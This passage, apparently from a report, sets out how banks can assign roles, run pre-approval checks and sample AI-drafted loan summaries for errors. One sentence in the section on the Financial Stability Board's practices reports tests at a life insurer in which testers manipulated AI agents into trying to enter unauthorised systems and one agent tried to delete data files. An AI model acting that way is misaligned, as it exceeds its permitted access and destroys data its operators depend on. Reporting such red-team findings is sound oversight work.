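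Even then, the reviewer might not recognise an AI error. Unless the credit memo marks which text a tool wrote, an omitted debt looks like an analyst's mistake, and the bank would probably record it as one. If the tool is one of those operating outside formal governance, it may have no owner to whom anyone could report repeated errors.

The vendor is better placed to notice a fault, because it may hear of the same one from several banks. But it has commercial reasons to keep quiet, so a bank can't assume that the vendor will tell it. American Banker's article on the Wolters Kluwer survey includes advice that banks need strong contract clauses requiring vendors to tell them when an incident occurs. Without such a clause, a bank could keep approving loans with a tool that its vendor already knows is missing related debts.

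## How banks can assign responsibility and document review

The distributor's bank could have stopped the misrouted loan if named people had made a few checks against its own records before anyone signed. No US regulator prescribes a set of checks for AI summaries. Some parts of a workable design for these checks are based on law or supervisory standards, some are based on voluntary guidance, and the rest are inferred from how the distributor's loan went wrong.

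### Before the tool reads a loan file

A bank should first decide what the tool may do. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) advises banks to establish the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The distributor's bank could state in writing that the tool may draft text for the credit memo but may not enter or change total exposure, the coverage ratio, the risk rating or policy exceptions in the loan system. The bank should enforce this with read-only access, because a written ban won't stop the tool from changing those fields if an employee later connects the two systems.

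The fullest official advice on who should do what is in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The board's advice doesn't bind banks. It published the final version on October 15. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), that version contains 12 voluntary practices and new material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. It also describes tests at a life insurer in which testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems and one agent tried to delete data files. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that the practices will influence supervisors even though they set no new standard.

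The distributor's bank would need five roles.

| Role | Answers for | Keep separate from | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case owner | The tool's purpose, tests, document supply and error log | The staff who test the tool | Guidance |
| Preparer | Every fact in the credit memo, whoever or whatever wrote the sentence | The approver and the independent reviewer | Reasoning |
| Approver | The decision, and having the authority to make it | The preparer | Supervisory standards and the board's delegation |
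| Independent reviewer | Confirming the key facts against their sources before approval | Anyone who reports to lending managers | Standards call for independent credit review; doing it before approval is reasoning |
| Person who can suspend the tool | Stopping it when errors appear | The use-case owner | Guidance on the power to stop; reasoning on the separation |

Credit administration staff at many banks already do a similar check, but only after approval. Having them confirm exposure a few days earlier should add little work.

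The use-case owner also needs the power to suspend the tool, but may hesitate to use it if the bank judges the owner by how many hours the tool saves. Someone outside the lending business should be able to stop the tool without the owner's consent, and restarting it should require both to agree. Suspension can be partial. The Financial Stability Board describes a graduated kill switch that moves a system from autonomous to human operation. A bank could stop using summaries for borrowers with related companies and keep them for everyone else, provided its analysts can still write the memos for those borrowers themselves.

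The draft also advises firms to record who is responsible at each stage of a tool's life, and to have staff who didn't help build the tool monitor it after launch. The record should include deputies, so that someone can stop the tool when the responsible person is away.

### Five conditions before a credit action

Once the tool has written a summary, the loan system should hold the file until it meets five conditions.

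| Condition | What someone has to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Routing figures come from source systems | Take exposure, coverage and the risk rating from the bank's records and the borrower's accounts, never from the summary | Reasoning |
| Each material claim links to a document | Open the document and confirm that it supports the claim | Reasoning, in support of supervisors' documentation standards |
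| The approver has enough authority | Compare the approver's limit with true total exposure | Supervisory standards and bank policy; law where the legal lending limit applies |
| The memo lists every policy exception | Compare each term and measure with policy, and record "none" only after checking | OCC booklet for examiners |
| The system locks the text at approval | Store exactly what each approver read and block later edits | Reasoning; Regulation B separately requires banks to keep information used in evaluating an application |

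The first condition matters most because if the summary never supplies the routing figures, an error in it can't by itself send the loan to the wrong person. But the bank's own records may also be incomplete. The preparer should therefore list the borrower's related parties from ownership records and tax returns before opening the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence the list.

A claim needs a link only if it is material, meaning it could change the approval path, the decision or the reasons for it. A claim that something is absent, such as "no related debts", has no supporting page, so it should link to the records that were checked, for example the ownership record and a list of the bank's loans to companies with the same owner.

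If someone finds a mistake after approval, the correction should go into the file as a separate, dated note. The bank should also store the prompt, the model version and a list of the documents the tool received. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms may want to log a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to help explain outputs. That log is weaker evidence than the document list because it is more text from the same model. The list would show that nobody had given the tool the distributor's ownership record.

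### A review record for the distributor's loan

A review record is the stored evidence of what a reviewer checked, against which source, and when, before a credit action. This is how one might look for the distributor's loan, with invented names and times:

- **Request:** $1.6 million, submitted to two officers for approval
- **Summary:** version 2, stored with its prompt, model version and document list
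- **Preparer:** D. Marsh, December 1, 2026, 10:15 a.m.
- **Independent reviewer:** R. Tully, December 2, 2026, 2:30 p.m.
- **Outcome:** held, then sent to the loan committee

| Condition | In the summary or request | What the reviewer found, and where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing figures | Exposure $2.7 million, coverage 1.41 | Exposure $3.6 million (loan system, ownership record); coverage 1.20 (accounts, less the insurance payout) | Fail |
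| Linked claims | "Stable and recurring" cash flow, with no link | $90,000 of the cash flow is a one-off insurance payout (accounts) | Fail |
| Authority | Two officers, limit $3.0 million | Exposure is $0.6 million over their limit (approval policy) | Fail |
| Exceptions | None | Coverage of 1.20 is below the 1.25 minimum (lending policy) | Fail |
| Locked text | Draft | The loan has not reached approval | Not applicable |

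The first condition stops the loan because the exposure in the bank's records doesn't match the summary. The reviewer has to enter the figure from the source instead of ticking a box, since a tick wouldn't show that anyone had opened the ownership record.

This loan would pass every check only after four failures, but the design is less safe than that suggests because the checks depend on one another. If the loan system didn't link the two companies and nobody opened the ownership record, the bank's own records would also put exposure at $2.7 million, and the authority check would pass. Excluding the insurance payout would still reduce coverage to 1.20 and send the loan to the committee as an exception, but the committee would decide without knowing about $0.9 million of debt. If the accounts also listed the payout under ordinary income and nobody questioned it, the loan would meet every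 condition. Two officers would approve it, and the file would appear to have been properly checked.

After the hold, the preparer corrects the memo and the use-case owner receives a copy of the failed record. The owner then has to find out why the tool never received the ownership record and search for other loans with the same gap.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a tool writes 5,000 summaries a year, 2 percent contain a material error, and reviewers catch 60 percent of those:

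- 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 summaries with a material error
- 100 × 0.60 = 60 caught
- 100 − 60 = 40 remaining, or 0.8 percent of all summaries

Both percentages are invented. The calculation also assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch, introduce none of their own, and catch the same share whatever mix of errors the tool makes.

That last assumption is doubtful, because wrong figures are easier to notice than omissions. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors are wrong figures, of which reviewers catch 90 percent, and 40 are omissions, of which they catch 15 percent. The first reviewer still catches 60 errors (54 wrong figures and 6 omissions), but 34 of the 40 left are omissions. A second reviewer with the same catch rates would leave about 30 errors, compared with 16 if they caught 60 percent of the remainder. For missing debts, taking exposure from the loan system would probably help much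 more than adding another reviewer.

To estimate the tool's error rate, the bank has to compare a random sample of summaries with the full loan files. Suppose it checks 300 summaries and finds no material errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.0099, so the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 1 percent. When a sample has no errors, 3 divided by the sample size approximates this bound. One error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

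A 1 percent error rate would still mean 50 bad summaries out of 5,000. But the clean sample rules out the 2 percent error rate in the first calculation, which would produce 300 clean summaries only about 0.2 percent of the time.

The bound holds only if the bank chooses the files at random, the tool and the mix of borrowers stay the same, and the checkers recognise every material error in the files they review. If they recognise only 60 percent of those errors, the upper bound rises to about 1.7 percent.

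Reviewers need a separate sample to measure rare errors. If 5 percent of borrowers have a related company, a random sample of 300 files will include about 15 of them. Even if none of those 15 summaries omits the related company, the omission rate for such borrowers could be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Among 5,000 summaries, about 250 would be for such borrowers, and a bank could check all those it knows about.

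### When to test the tool again

A clean sample is evidence only about the version of the tool that wrote those summaries. The bank should test again when:

- the vendor updates the model, or someone changes the prompt;
- the tool starts receiving a new type of document or gains access to another system;
- the bank changes its approval limits or lending policy;
- a loan review, a complaint or a default reveals a material error;
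- reviewers' corrections rise sharply or almost stop.

The Financial Stability Board's draft supports part of this list. It advises firms to repeat their pre-launch tests over time, tell the people affected about updates, and investigate staff who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. The triggers based on lending policy and loan reviews are this report's own reasoning.

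When reviewers make fewer corrections, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A bank can find out which by giving reviewers test files with known errors, kept separate from live loans. The results would also provide a measured catch rate to replace the one assumed in the first calculation.

Before a new version goes live, the use-case owner should run it on a fixed set of old files with known answers, including the distributor's file. This shows only whether known failures have returned, so the bank also needs a fresh random sample afterwards to look for new ones. For poor results, the Financial Stability Board suggests options such as restricting a tool to lower-risk work or supervising it more closely, in many cases only until the firm fixes the cause.

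All this is harder when a vendor controls the model. McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they didn't design and can't see into. The draft advises firms that can't return to an earlier version themselves to secure timely information and compensating controls in the contract. For a summarising tool, the most useful terms would be advance notice of model changes and the right to stay on the old version until testing is complete.

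A bank shouldn't expect the vendor to cover its losses. According to the opinion article in American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Under such a cap, if the distributor's bank paid $100,000 a year for its tool and lost the whole $1.6 million loan, it could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor.

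### Small banks and low-stakes uses

A bank with eight people in lending can't staff five separate roles for every loan. The Financial Stability Board accepts that smaller firms may modify practices or apply only the relevant ones. It also observed that some banks with limited AI use keep their AI inventories on spreadsheets. A one-page form would be enough for a small bank's review record.

Some roles can be combined. The chief credit officer could be responsible for the tool, and a director could also have the authority to suspend it. The preparer shouldn't approve the loan or act as its independent reviewer, because someone who overlooked the related company once will probably overlook it again. A director who doesn't make loans could do the review, or the bank could hire an outside loan reviewer.

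Sampling works less well for small banks. A bank that produces 200 summaries a year can't sample 300, and a sample of 60 with no errors would give an upper bound of about 5 percent on the error rate. Such a bank would do better to check every summary against the file in the first year. That removes the sampling uncertainty, though the checker could still miss something.

Whether a summary gets lighter treatment should depend more on what it can affect than on the size of the loan. If the tool condenses a site visit report for an internal meeting, the bank can skip the claim links and the independent reviewer. For a credit action, the bank should keep the exposure and authority checks even when the request is small, because a $50,000 credit line can take the total exposure to a group of related companies over an officer's approval limit.

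### How the design compares with the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework

Banks can start from the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which a partnership headed by the Treasury announced in February 2026, according to Illinois Lawyer Now (2026). It adapts a general AI framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The U.S. Treasury describes it as practical tools for evaluating uses of AI and building accountability into decisions to deploy them. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes the framework, so it is not a regulation.

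The framework lists 230 control objectives, each a policy, process or step that reduces a risk from AI. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), written by contributors to the project, divides them into 81 on governance, 47 on mapping risks, 59 on measuring them and 43 on managing them. Each objective comes with five example controls (1,150 in total) and four examples of evidence. One objective is for a firm to identify the laws and contracts that apply to its AI and build them into its policies and operations. Storing the exact summary the approver read could help a bank meet that objective for Regulation B's records rule.

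| | The five conditions | The framework |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | One loan at a time | The whole organisation |
| Roles | Five named people | No role-specific instructions |
| Evidence | A completed review record | Four examples for each objective |
| Lighter treatment depends on | What the summary can affect | How far the organisation has adopted AI |

The framework is much broader because it covers security, fairness and operational resilience, which the five conditions largely ignore. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler emphasises in *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* that many of the controls correspond to ownership assignments and evidence that should withstand an audit. But neither the firm's list of topics nor KPMG's mentions approval authority. A bank could assign an owner to every control and still let two officers approve the distributor's loan.

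The framework's stages could also mislead a bank. A questionnaire places the organisation in one of four stages of AI adoption, and Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists 21, 126, 193 and 230 objectives for them, respectively. According to KPMG, AI at the second stage is limited to non-critical tasks and doesn't handle sensitive data, while at the third stage it drives some outcomes. An AI tool that drafts loan summaries handles the sensitive data in loan files, and its figures may determine who approves a loan. A bank that uses AI only for this might still choose the second stage because drafting sounds non-critical, and it would then have 67 fewer objectives than at the third.

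The stage also describes the whole organisation, so a bank that otherwise uses little AI could overlook one consequential tool. The questionnaire does include questions about business impact and data sensitivity, which should help if the person answering them knows how the bank routes loans.

The framework may also need updating, because KPMG's reference documents for it include the 2011 guidance on model risk, which federal agencies replaced in April. For a lending summary, it would make sense to apply the five conditions first, because they protect the approval path directly, and then use the framework to find what they miss, such as security.

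### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

How much time a bank saves with a summarising tool depends on how much of the file the reviewer still has to read. Suppose the tool saves two hours per memo and the checks required by the conditions take 30 minutes. Over 5,000 summaries, the bank saves 10,000 hours and spends 2,500 on checking. If reviewers catch 60 material errors, as in the earlier calculation, each error caught takes about 42 hours of staff time. That time probably costs a few thousand dollars, which is small beside a $1.6 million loan, though most misrouted loans would be repaid anyway.

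These times are invented, and a bank should measure its own. Part of the 30 minutes isn't new work, because someone had to add up exposure and look for exceptions before AI. If a tool saves time only when nobody does that work, the bank is saving time by skipping a control.

The objection is right about some loans. Tracing who owns what in a group of 15 companies might take most of a day, and a summary written before that work is finished saves almost no time. Analysts should probably write those memos without the tool.

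### Do named people become scapegoats?

The American Banker article asks bankers whether they can say whose name should be on the examination finding. That wording makes naming people sound like choosing in advance whom to blame. If a bank named five people and changed nothing else, it could create five of what Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for technology they barely control.

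Banks protect people in oversight roles by giving them real power. The Financial Stability Board defines oversight as meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The independent reviewer therefore needs access to the ownership record, enough time to read it, and the power to hold a loan without a manager's permission. A bank that can't provide this shouldn't assign the role. The draft also suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions, which would help a reviewer whose holds annoy the lending team.

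Written roles can protect employees from blame as well as expose them to it. NIST calls policies and procedures "fundamental to individual and organizational accountability" and warns that risk management can be subjective without them. In the distributor's case, the stored summary and document list would show that the two officers never received the ownership record and that other people had chosen what the tool could read.

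No control design can stop a bank from punishing the most junior person involved. It would help to require every investigation to examine the tool's inputs and the reviewer's workload before examining anyone's conduct. This proposal is based on reasoning, and a bank under pressure after a large loss might ignore the rule.

### Is human review too weak to rely on?

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board had questioned human-in-the-loop review as a way of governing AI. The executives suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important.

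The industry had raised similar doubts earlier. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants thought traditional controls were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. The February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) is milder. Members of the consortium, a group of firms and other experts that advises the central bank, thought human-in-the-loop review could come under growing strain once agentic AI spreads from back offices to market-facing work.

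These doubts are consistent with research showing that reviewers catch AI errors mostly when they have information the tool lacks. They apply less strongly to commercial lending in one respect, because a loan officer usually has days to decide while a trading system may act in milliseconds, although the officer may also have forty files to clear.

When the exposure figure comes from the loan system, the distributor's file goes to a higher approver even if everyone who reads the summary believes it, so the design doesn't depend mainly on a reader noticing that something is missing. The use-case owner, the random samples and the power to suspend the tool provide the accountability for the whole process that the officials seem to want.

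That accountability can't replace the approver, whose authority comes from the board. The Financial Stability Board's June draft, published less than three weeks after the article, still recommends that a human approve each decision where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives a health insurance claim as an example. A commercial loan also fits that description. The Bank of England's June minutes likewise treat a human in the loop as one feature alongside adversarial testing, accountability and auditable records of decisions.

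The objection is still partly right, because no system will add the distributor's debts to the other company's until a person or a reliable data feed has linked both companies to the same owner. If everyone misses the link, the checkers could still find it later in the random sample, but only if they search the ownership records afresh instead of starting from the list in the memo.
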